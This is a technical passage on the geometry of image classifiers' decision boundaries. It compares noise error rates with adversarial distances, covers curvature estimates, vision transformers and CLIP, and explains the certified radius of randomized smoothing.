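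The panda's ratio of 0.76 is thus compatible with flat boundaries. The attack found an image labeled "indri" much closer to the original than the nearest one labeled "poodle", and some noisy copies that the network would otherwise label "poodle" may fall in the indri region. The frog's ratio of at least 1.39 is not compatible with flat boundaries, so the boundary bends unless the attack missed a closer image labeled "frog".

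### A bend too slight to see

Take a single boundary at distance D and let it bend by the same small amount in every direction. Write x₁ for the movement straight towards the boundary and x⊥ for the movement in all the other directions. Near the image, the boundary is then approximately

x₁ = D − (κ/2)‖x⊥‖²,

where κ is the curvature, one divided by the radius of the bend. A positive κ means that the boundary curves around the image, and a negative κ means that it curves away.

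For Gaussian noise, ‖x⊥‖² is close to σ²(n − 1) for nearly every noisy copy, where n is the number of pixel values. The bend therefore moves the boundary by almost the same amount for all of them, and noise causes errors as often as it would with a flat boundary at distance

D − κσ²(n − 1)/2.

With n = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and κ = 0.005, the shift is 0.077. If the nearest error is at 0.31, the error rate under noise implies a distance of 0.23, and the ratio of measured to implied distance is 1.33. With κ = −0.005, the implied distance is 0.39 and the ratio is 0.80. The bend has a radius of 200, so it would be invisible on a slice through image space.

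At a 1% error rate, the linear prediction roughly holds if the boundary's radius of curvature is at least n times the implied distance, where n is the number of input dimensions. At n times the implied distance, the shift is about 9% of that distance. This radius is about 700 for a CIFAR-10 image with an implied distance of 0.23, and about 30,000 for a 224 × 224 colour image with an implied distance of 0.2.

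The same boundary curvature matters more for a robust network, because it takes stronger noise to reach a 1% error rate and the shift caused by curvature grows with σ². If adversarial training makes the implied distance seven times as long, the curvature has to fall to one seventh for the boundary to stay proportionally as close to the linear prediction.

Real boundaries bend differently in different directions. The *principal curvatures* measure the bend in each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along the boundary, and their average is the *mean curvature*. The average shift depends only on the mean curvature, so bends towards and away from the image can cancel. A few strong bends can also shift the boundary as much, on average, as thousands of slight ones (five directions with a radius of 0.33 match 3,071 with a radius of 200). The shift from the few strong bends varies more from one noisy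 copy to the next.

Fawzi and colleagues proved their law for random m-dimensional subspaces, provided that the boundary's curvature times the distance to it is at most 0.2m/n, or less when m is small. They define curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary everywhere on both sides. For a single random direction (m = 1), the bend with a radius of 200 makes this product more than 20 times the limit. Because this kind of curvature is hard to estimate in high dimensions, they used two-dimensional slices to argue that real boundaries are flat enough, though they note that the curvature in a slice is not the quantity in their theorem.

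Franceschi and colleagues use a condition that is easier to relate to the distance ratio. They call a boundary *locally approximately flat* if, within a certain distance of the image, it stays between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D from the image. If nearly all the noise stays within that distance of the image, the implied distance must lie between (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D. The bend with a radius of 200 has γ = 0.25, which allows ratios from 0.80 to 1.33, the two values above.

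### Telling the two causes apart

Both causes make the implied distance change with σ in almost the same way. The table gives the implied distance for one curved boundary at a distance of 0.31 with κ = 0.005, and for nine flat, perpendicular boundaries at a distance of 0.306.

| σ | One curved boundary | Nine flat boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
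| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The implied distances alone therefore can't show which cause is responsible, but the labels of the errors can. With one curved boundary, every error has the same wrong label, while nine equally distant boundaries produce nine wrong labels equally often. Counting the errors already provides the data for this check.

For a single curved boundary, plotting the implied distance against σ² gives a straight line. Extending the line to σ = 0 gives the true distance, and its slope gives the mean curvature. The lowest noise levels are the most useful for this fit, but they produce the fewest errors.

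### Measuring distances in many directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance and curvature of boundaries near real images. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all four of their networks classified correctly. The networks were two ResNet-50s and two larger wide residual networks. One network in each pair was trained ordinarily and the other adversarially, with perturbations of size 0.5.

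For each image, they looked for the shortest perturbation that caused an error while keeping all pixel values in range. Their optimiser minimised the sum of the perturbation's length, multiplied by a penalty weight, and the reciprocal of the network's loss. They then searched for the shortest error-causing perturbation perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50 for each image.

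The paper lists the accuracy that remains at each perturbation length. Dividing by the accuracy on clean images gives the share of the 100 images that had no error within that length:

| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
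| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The median distance to the nearest error is slightly over 0.1 for the ordinary network and roughly 0.8 for the adversarially trained one.

The distance along the tenth direction tests whether the boundary is flat. If the only boundary were flat and the attack were exact, the attack would find no second direction, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest route runs parallel to the boundary. An inexact attack could still reach a flat boundary along ten perpendicular directions, but the longest of these routes would be at least √10 times the shortest distance to the boundary.

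For 89 of the 100 images, the ordinary network had errors within 0.25 along the tenth direction. If there were only one boundary and it were flat, the nearest errors for these images would be within 0.08. But the attack found no errors within 0.1 for 54 of the 100 images, so at least 43 images belong to both groups. For those 43, either the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error by more than a quarter, or there is more than one boundary, or the boundary is strongly curved.

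Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions within each subspace spanned by these perturbations and searched along each for the boundary. The distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions. They conclude that errors are not isolated, contrary to what Szegedy and colleagues had suspected. This rules out tiny, scattered pockets as the usual source of the errors they found. But 50 dimensions are few compared with 3,072, and random noise would still almost never land in a region that is wide in 50 directions and thin in all the others.

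### Which way do boundaries bend?

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 images from the set. The usual ReLU activation function gives a boundary made of flat pieces, which have no curvature, so they trained versions with a smooth activation function, which barely changed the accuracy. At each point, they computed all the principal curvatures from the first and second derivatives of the difference between two class scores.

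Their positive curvature corresponds to a positive κ in the formula above, so it raises the distance ratio. They describe a boundary with positive curvature as bowing "inward towards x", where x is the image, which could mean that it curves around the image or bulges towards it. But they add that the boundary point closest to an image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the point's distance from the image. That limit applies only to a boundary that curves around the image, because a tighter curve would bring some other part of the boundary closer.

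Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. For the ordinary network, the mean curvature near the images tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, more along the directions in which the attack had found errors than along random ones. A smaller test of the wide residual networks, on ten images, gave similar results. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization and Vice Versa* (2019) had already reported that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, and that penalizing curvature during training makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does.

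An older measurement by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) is harder to compare. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, they computed the principal curvatures of two small CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries at the boundary point nearest each of 1,000 images. Most were close to zero, a few were large, and the average was negative. But the sign depends on which class's score they subtracted from the other, and they don't state the order explicitly. If they subtracted the other class's score from that of the image's own class, negative curvature means that the boundary curves around the image, the opposite of what it means for Paiton and colleagues.

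Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong because they give the wrong curvature for spheres, where the right answer is known. The errors in one of the two formulas they tested are exactly those that one extra zero among the curvatures would produce, which would hardly affect the mean in 3,072 dimensions. The other formula, from the 2017 paper, works only if the gradient has length 1. The printed formula doesn't state this condition, but the calculation may still have met it.

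### Does the curvature explain the deviations?

When the boundary has negative mean curvature, it bends away from the image, so noise causes fewer errors than it would with a flat boundary, and the ratio of measured to implied distance falls below 1. This matches the direction of the difference in Ford and colleagues' ordinary networks, whose true ratios were probably slightly below 1.

Paiton and colleagues plot the curvatures without giving figures for them, so the size of curvature's effect on the implied distance is unknown. For an image with an implied distance of 0.11, a mean curvature of about −0.003 would make the implied distance 9% too long. Individual principal curvatures can be a thousand times larger, so the mean has to be measured very precisely.

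If adversarial training flattens a boundary that used to bend away from the image, the ratio should rise towards 1 and stop there. In the clean-image comparison, the adversarially trained network's ratio exceeded 1, so flattening alone doesn't explain the result.

Nearby classes explain little of this. The ResNet-50 with adversarial training spread its errors near an image more evenly over the wrong classes for eight of the ten original classes. Averaged over all ten, the entropy of the wrong labels rose from 1.52 to 1.70. If these values use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 4.6 and 5.5 equally common wrong classes. With that many flat, perpendicular boundaries, the ratio of measured to implied distance would be about 1.22 and 1.25, respectively, an increase of only about 0.03.

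A slight positive mean curvature would explain much more. Suppose the nearest error is at 0.84 and the ratio is 1.5. The implied distance is then 0.56, and a bend around the image with a radius of about 320 would account for the whole difference. Such a boundary is very flat, so adversarial training could reduce nearly all the principal curvatures and still leave the small positive average needed to explain the difference. The random-walk test in the previous section suggested a bend in this direction, but Paiton and colleagues don't report a positive average for their adversarially trained networks.

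The reported curvatures also describe the boundary only at points about 0.1 or 0.8 from the image, while noisy copies are 5 or more away. The boundary may well bend differently at that distance. A better test would measure the noise error rate, the distance to the nearest error and the mean curvature for the same images and networks. It would measure curvature both at the nearest boundary points and at those that noise reaches.

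### Predicting the error rate from a linearised network

Han and colleagues used the linear prediction in reverse, calculating the error rate under noise from a linear approximation of the network. For each wrong class i, let gᵢ be the right class's score minus the score of class i. If the scores are linear, the distance to the boundary with class i is gᵢ/‖∇gᵢ‖, where ∇gᵢ is the gradient of gᵢ with respect to the input. Han and colleagues divided these distances by the noise's standard deviation σ and entered them into a multivariate normal distribution function that accounts for the angles between the boundaries, so a noisy copy that crosses two boundaries is counted only once.

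They tried two ways of making the network linear:

- The *Taylor estimator* uses the scores and gradients at the clean image.
- The *MMSE estimator* (minimum mean squared error) uses their averages over noisy copies, which give the best linear fit over the whole region that the noise covers.

The difference between the MMSE and Taylor estimators is closely related to the curvature shift. For a boundary that bends equally in every direction, averaging the score over noisy copies lowers it by exactly the amount that corresponds to κσ²(n − 1)/2. The MMSE estimator, unlike the Taylor estimator, therefore corrects for mean curvature. In the example with κ = 0.005 and a nearest error at 0.31, the Taylor estimator would predict an error rate of 0.1%, and the MMSE estimator would predict the correct 1%.

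Han and colleagues compared the MMSE and Taylor estimators with sampling that used 10,000 noisy copies per image. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the MMSE estimator was the most accurate, with the Taylor estimator close behind, and both became less accurate as σ increased. For 50 images on a GPU, sampling took 35 seconds, the MMSE estimator took 2 seconds with five noisy copies per image, and the Taylor estimator took less than 1 second.

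These results support the linear prediction less strongly than they seem to, because accuracy here refers to the probability that the network is right. In the example above, the Taylor estimator gives 99.9% and the true value is 99.0%. The two differ by less than one percentage point, but the estimated error rate is too low by a factor of ten and the distance ratio is 1.33. At low noise levels, nearly every probability is close to 100%, so even a poor estimator looks accurate. Comparing the distances that the two probabilities imply would be more informative.

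The error grows with σ, as it would if curvature were the cause. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the shift is κσ(n − 1)/2, so doubling σ doubles the shift. Han and colleagues also give an upper bound on each estimator's error, but for more than two classes the bound multiplies the curvature terms of all the boundaries together. The bound for the Taylor estimator would then be zero if any one boundary were flat, however strongly the others curved, which can't be right. The two-class bound doesn't have this problem.

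For the networks trained with a gradient penalty, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 94% to 85% as the penalty increased. The predictions that stayed accurate up to stronger noise for these networks came from the MMSE estimator. This estimator already corrects for mean curvature, so its accuracy doesn't show that the mean curvature is small. The gap between the two estimators would show whether it is, and for an adversarially trained network, the sign of the gap would show whether the boundary bends around the image.

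## Does the comparison come out differently across kinds of network?

Nearly everything known about distance ratios comes from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The table lists the network designs for which researchers have compared the effect of random perturbations with adversarial distances.

| Study | Network | Data | Pixel values per image | What it compared |
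|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Gaussian noise; clean and noisy images |
| Ford and colleagues | Inception v3 | ImageNet | about 150,000 | Gaussian noise; clean and noisy images |
| Franceschi and colleagues | VGG-19 | ImageNet | 150,528 | Uniform and uneven Gaussian noise; clean images |
| Fawzi and colleagues | LeNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 784 and 3,072 | Random subspaces; clean images |
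| Fawzi and colleagues | VGG-F, VGG-19 | ImageNet | 150,528 | Random subspaces; clean images |
| Georgiev and colleagues | LeNet and residual networks | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 784 and 3,072 | Gaussian noise; noisy images only |

The image size for Inception v3, roughly 224 × 224 pixels, is inferred from Ford and colleagues' plot, where the noise has a length of 31.4 at σ = 0.08. The network usually takes images of 299 × 299 pixels.

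No study seems to report both noise error rates and minimum ℓ2 distances for the same images on a vision transformer, or on a large network pretrained on images and text. Separate results on noise and on attacks exist, but they don't give a distance ratio, so it is an open question whether the linear prediction holds for these kinds of network.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and uses attention to combine information across them. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) came closest to measuring both adversarial distances and error rates under Gaussian noise. They ran two minimum-norm attacks on transformers, ResNets and MLP-Mixers, a design with neither filters nor attention. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with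 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise.

| Network | Pretraining | Carlini-Wagner distance | DeepFool distance | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet-21K | 0.468 | 0.425 | 58.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0.408 | 0.308 | not given |
| Mixer-B/16 | None | 0.375 | 0.339 | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.371 | 0.287 | 39.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Images with hashtags | 0.380 | 0.149 | 52.0% |

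Each attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, so the smaller distance in each row is the better estimate. By these estimates, the pretrained transformer's errors are about 1.5 times as far away as the ordinary ResNet-50's. Without pretraining, the transformer's errors are 7% farther away than the ResNet-50's, and a larger transformer's are closer than the ResNet-50's, at 0.261.

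The attacks are too inaccurate to measure differences this small. On the pretrained ResNet-50, the Carlini-Wagner distance is over 2.5 times the DeepFool distance, even though DeepFool was much weaker than Carlini-Wagner in the benchmark described earlier. DeepFool also finds perturbations that are longer than necessary. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) added a step that turns the perturbation towards a right angle with the boundary, because the shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at that angle. This cut the median distance on a CIFAR-10 network from 0.15 to 0.10.

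The pretrained ResNet-50 is the exception. It is more robust to corruption than the ordinary ResNet-50, yet its nearest errors are about half as far away. If it is also more robust to Gaussian noise, its distance ratio must be less than about half the ordinary network's, assuming that DeepFool overshoots equally on both. Benz and colleagues show the Gaussian noise results only in a plot, averaged over images and noise strengths.

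Later work mostly attributes the apparent advantage of transformers to differences in training. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, concludes that early studies often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. When the training matched, convolutional networks did as well or better against PGD. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives much the same account of the literature. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), larger networks and larger pretraining sets tended to improve results against attacks, which would have favoured the transformers in those early comparisons.

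*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) measured how hard it is to find an error when the attack can search only a restricted set of directions. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained transformer scored almost the same as a ResNet-18 with similar data augmentation, and ℓ2 attacks fooled the transformer on every image.

*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) measured how far an image had to move before Swin-T, another transformer, classified it differently. After a random jump away from the original image, the remaining distance was shorter. If the decision boundary were flat, a random jump would be as likely to lead away from it as towards it, so the typical distance should stay the same. A boundary that curves around the image would explain the shorter distance, and the distance ratio would then be above 1. But the paper attributes the change to the attack working better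 from the new starting point, which would mean that the distances measured from the original images were too long.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers 229 trained networks of ten designs, including two families of transformers that would suit a proper test. It reports accuracy within fixed perturbation limits, so the test would still need a minimum-norm attack to measure the adversarial distances.

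### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of images with accompanying text. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest match. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ordinary supervised networks of the same design. The table gives their accuracies on ImageNet, with the noise results averaged over five strengths, and their median ℓ∞ adversarial distances, measured with DeepFool.

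| Design | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Gaussian noise | Share of accuracy kept | Median ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.1% | 29.3% | 38% | 0.0020 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 19.6% | 33% | 0.0002 |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 78.7% | 44.1% | 56% | 0.0049 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4% | 37.2% | 59% | 0.0008 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 84.2% | 54.1% | 64% | 0.0040 |
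| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 68.4% | 39.5% | 58% | 0.0009 |

Under noise, CLIP keeps about the same share of its accuracy as the supervised networks do, but its adversarial distances are four to ten times shorter. These results suggest, but don't establish, that CLIP's errors are much closer than its noise error rate implies.

Part of the gap may come from including misclassified clean images in the medians as distance zero. If so, 40% of the CLIP ResNet-50's distances are zero, and its median is the 17th percentile of the distances for images it classifies correctly, compared with the 34th for the supervised network. This difference could produce a factor of about two, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

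The choice of norm is a bigger obstacle. A change of at most 0.0002 to each of 150,528 pixel values has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.08, so the CLIP ResNet-50 has very close errors in ℓ2 as well. For the supervised ResNet-50, the same calculation shows only that the median ℓ2 distance is below 0.8, so we don't know how the two networks compare in ℓ2.

The noise figures also come from saved, compressed images. Ford and colleagues found that compression lowered an ordinary Inception v3's average accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 36.6%, but lowered the noise-trained version's from 67.5% to 40.3%. Nobody seems to have checked which of these drops CLIP's would be closer to.

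On CIFAR-10, *CLIPure* (2025) reports that undefended CLIP's accuracy falls from 95.2% to zero when an attack can make changes of length 0.5. This is unsurprising, because the ordinary residual network that Paiton and colleagues tested also had an error within 0.5 of every image.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how far perturbations such as compression and blur move a network's internal representation of an image. The representations generally moved less in transformers than in ResNets, and more in larger CLIP models than in smaller ones. But less movement does not necessarily mean fewer errors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the largest CLIP ResNet kept 54% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise and the smallest kept 33%.

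### How much of image space does a class fill?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain adversarial examples without using noise error rates. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They argue that this set extends in so many directions that every image is close to it.

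To sample the region, they start from an image of pure random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. From up to a million such samples they compute the *participation ratio*,

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their n principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

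| Network | Dimensions of image space | Participation ratio of the confident region | The same for real images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP with 32 × 32 inputs | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
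| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, the threshold was a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and description, while real photographs typically reach 0.3. The images that met it for a string of random letters filled as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom". A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave lower estimates for the trained networks, but it underestimates high dimensions. Its estimate for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was at least 500, compared with about 20 for real images.

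Salvatore and colleagues tested their explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70% against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. More robust networks tended to have confident regions of lower dimension, and these regions lay farther from the random starting images. The average squared distance rose from near zero to about 600, which corresponds to a distance of about 24. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances and the same ranking of networks, at least for the "truck" class. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

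This measurement differs from the noise comparison because it uses the confident region instead of the error set. Halving all of a network's class scores changes no labels, so the noise error rate and the distance to the nearest error stay the same. But the probabilities become less extreme, so the confident region shrinks and moves farther away. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the right class even on test images they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often assign over 95%. The longer distances for robust networks may therefore partly reflect their lower confidence.

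A linear classifier would also produce a dimension of nearly 3,072. With two classes and a flat boundary, the sampling method moves each noise image straight to the edge of the confident region. If every image has to move, the samples lose their variation in that one direction and keep it in the other 3,071. The participation ratio is therefore about 3,071 however far away the boundary is (ignoring the limits on pixel values).

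The figure for the ordinary network may mostly reflect the starting noise. A million images of uniform noise alone would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below the true dimension because the sample is finite. The ordinary network becomes confident after only tiny changes to the noise, so its samples are still nearly pure noise. The link between high dimension and short distance is therefore partly a result of the method.

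Salvatore and colleagues illustrate their argument with an ellipsoid-shaped region. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. Even the smaller figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, roughly 70 times the typical distance to an error for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so high dimension alone can't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small. Robustness also doesn't always require a large drop in dimension. One network with 43% robust accuracy had a "frog" region with a participation ratio of 3,016.

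For ordinary networks, Salvatore and colleagues' account based on dimension is compatible with Ford and colleagues' account based on errors in noise. A half-space has the full dimension of the input space, and the noise error rate indicates how far away it is. Salvatore and colleagues nevertheless contrast the two accounts and present dimension as the critical factor. The accounts would be rival explanations if dimension predicted the distance to the nearest error better than the noise error rate did, but Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure noise error rates.

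### Input resolution

Higher resolution makes the noise vector longer but doesn't change the implied distance if σ and μ are fixed. The table shows this for μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, where the implied distance is 0.233.

| Image | Pixel values | Typical length of the noise | Noise length divided by implied distance | Implied distance spread evenly, in steps of the 256-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
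| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 2.8 | 12 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 5.5 | 24 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 38.8 | 167 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 51.8 | 223 | 0.11 |

So the same distance is much harder to see in a large image, and the contrast with random noise looks more dramatic, even if both classifiers are linear. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise grows with its input dimension. This is true of the length of the noise it can withstand, but the tolerated σ doesn't change if the boundary stays at the same distance.

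The boundary may not stay at the same distance when the resolution changes. For example, enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into a block of 49. If a linear classifier averages each block and then applies its original weights, the averaging reduces the noise by a factor of 7, so the classifier tolerates seven times the σ. The nearest error also moves seven times farther away, from 0.233 to 1.63, because the perturbation now has to change all 49 pixels in a block. Since σ and the distance to the nearest error grow by the same factor, the distance ratio is still 1.

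Raw distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are therefore hard to compare, and the ratio is better for this purpose. Networks such as CLIP enlarge small images before classifying them, which also lengthens any perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has length 3.5 after the enlargement above, so the noise and the attack must both be applied to the same version of the image.

Agreement with the linear prediction is also a stricter test at higher resolution. At the same σ, a given mean curvature would move an ImageNet network about 49 times as far from the prediction as a CIFAR-10 network, because the shift grows with the number of pixel values. Most of Ford and colleagues' points lay near the predicted line on both datasets, so at similar noise levels the ImageNet results put a much tighter limit on the mean curvature.

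## What happens when a classifier votes over noisy copies of its input?

For an ordinary network, the implied distance is only an estimate of how far a clean image is from its nearest error. A simple change to the classifier turns it into a guarantee. Instead of labelling the image once, the new classifier labels many noisy copies and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c).

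Here f is the base network and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This method is called *randomized smoothing*. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for it, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one. Cohen and colleagues then proved the strongest guarantee possible given the base network's class probabilities.

### The guarantee

Suppose there are two classes and the base network assigns a share p of the noisy copies to the winning class, A. Shifting the image x by δ moves the centre of the noisy copies to x + δ without changing the noise distribution. The vote stays at A as long as more than half of the new copies are in A's region, so whether the shift can change the vote depends on how far it can lower A's share.

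Nothing is known about the network except p, so we need the worst case. Compared with the original cloud, the shifted cloud has a probability density at a point z that is larger by a factor of

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

This factor depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. If A's region includes points with a high factor and leaves out points with a lower one, swapping them in equal amounts keeps p the same but reduces A's share after the shift. Once no such swap remains, A's region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics.) The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, and the shift moves the image straight towards it, so A's share falls to

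Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

If the base network assigns class A with probability p to copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then A keeps more than half of the vote under any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). This holds for any base network. If A is the correct class, the error rate under noise is μ = 1 − p, and the guaranteed radius is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the implied distance.

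Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They show that moving an image changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most the distance moved divided by σ, so the implied distance can't shrink by more than the image moves. The vote only changes where the implied distance reaches zero, so the image has to move at least as far as the implied distance at its starting point.

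The guaranteed radius is exact when the base network is linear. More than half of the noisy copies always fall on the image's own side of a flat boundary, so the vote and the base network agree everywhere. The implied distance is then the true distance to the boundary, and a slightly longer perturbation can change the vote. Since a linear network could have produced the same p, p alone can't justify a larger radius.

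With more than two classes, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. At σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.58 if all the remaining copies go to one class and 0.67 if they are spread evenly over nine. Cohen and colleagues' procedure always assumes the first case, which is safe but slightly pessimistic.

### An estimate, an upper bound and a guarantee

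If the base network correctly classifies 99% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.25, the implied distance is 0.58. This is an estimate of the distance from the clean image to the base network's nearest error, and an upper bound on the median distance from the noisy copies to their nearest errors. It is also a lower bound on the distance from the clean image to the vote's nearest error.

The table shows all three distances for some of the error sets from earlier sections, scaled to this example. The distances are calculated for two classes and 3,072 pixel values.

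| Error set of the base network | Base network, clean image (estimate: 0.58) | Base network, median noisy copy (at most 0.58) | Vote, clean image (at least 0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-space | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Beyond a boundary that curves gently around the image | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Everything outside a ball around the image | 14.3 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| The same, plus a tiny ball of errors near the image | 0.05 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

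Voting removes the tiny pocket of errors in the last row, because almost no noisy copies land there. But it can also bring errors closer. In the third row, the base network is right everywhere in a ball of radius 14.3 around the image, yet a shift of only 3.4 moves half of the noisy copies out of that ball and changes the vote.

The second row matters most for real networks. A gentle bend doubles the base network's distance to its nearest error but leaves the vote's distance almost exactly equal to the guaranteed distance. Attacking the vote therefore tests whether the errors that noise reaches are arranged roughly like a half-space. Slight curvature hardly affects this test, although it can make the linear prediction inaccurate for the base network.

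### Computing the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies, compute a lower confidence limit on p from another 100,000, and put that limit into the formula. The resulting radius is valid with 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, the procedure took 110 seconds per image on one graphics card.

The number of copies also caps the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25. To certify a radius of 5 at σ = 1, the network would have to label about 24 million copies without error. The splitting methods described earlier need far fewer runs, but Cohen and colleagues decided against them because they seemed to lack formal guarantees of accuracy.

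Everyday predictions need fewer copies, but the classifier abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happens more often when there are few. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention more likely with a perturbation slightly shorter than the guaranteed radius. Such a perturbation can't make the wrong class win, but it can bring the vote close to a tie.

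### Attacks beyond the guaranteed radius

If the base network is linear, an attack should succeed on every image with a perturbation just longer than the guaranteed radius R. Cohen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, using only images that the vote classified correctly and with a certifiable radius. PGD changed the vote on 17% of these images with perturbations of length up to 1.5R, and on 53% with perturbations up to 2R.

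So about half of the images had an error within twice the guaranteed radius. For the rest, the nearest error may have been farther away than the linear prediction, but there are other possible explanations, including the cap on R. If a linear network's boundary were 2 away from an image, the procedure could certify a radius of at most about 0.98 at the 99% confidence used in this experiment. An attack at twice that radius would fail even though the linear prediction was exactly right.

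Cohen and colleagues point out that the attack also maximised the wrong quantity. It searched for a perturbation that raised the network's average loss over noisy copies, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. A few copies with very high loss can dominate this average without affecting the vote. Suppose one perturbation leaves the right class at a probability of 0.9 on nine copies out of ten and lowers it to 10⁻²⁰ on the tenth, while another lowers it to 0.4 on every copy. With two classes, only the second perturbation changes the vote, but the attack would select the first because its average loss is 4.7, compared with 0.9 for the second.

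Salman and colleagues average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The loss is then 0.2 for the first perturbation and 0.9 for the second, so the attack picks the right one. They ran this version of PGD for 20 steps on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, using up to 128 noisy copies to estimate each gradient. With one copy, the attack did worse than an ordinary attack on the base network. Adding copies improved it and narrowed the gap between the accuracy under attack and the guaranteed accuracy. Using more than 128 copies did not noticeably help.

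They plot accuracy against perturbation length and don't give success rates at multiples of each image's radius. But another of their results limits the size of the gap. They trained base networks on noisy copies of images perturbed by the new attack, and the *certified accuracy* of these networks was higher than the accuracy of the older networks under attack. Certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least that distance.

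| Distance (CIFAR-10) | Certified accuracy of the older networks | Their accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | below 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | below 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% | below 29% |
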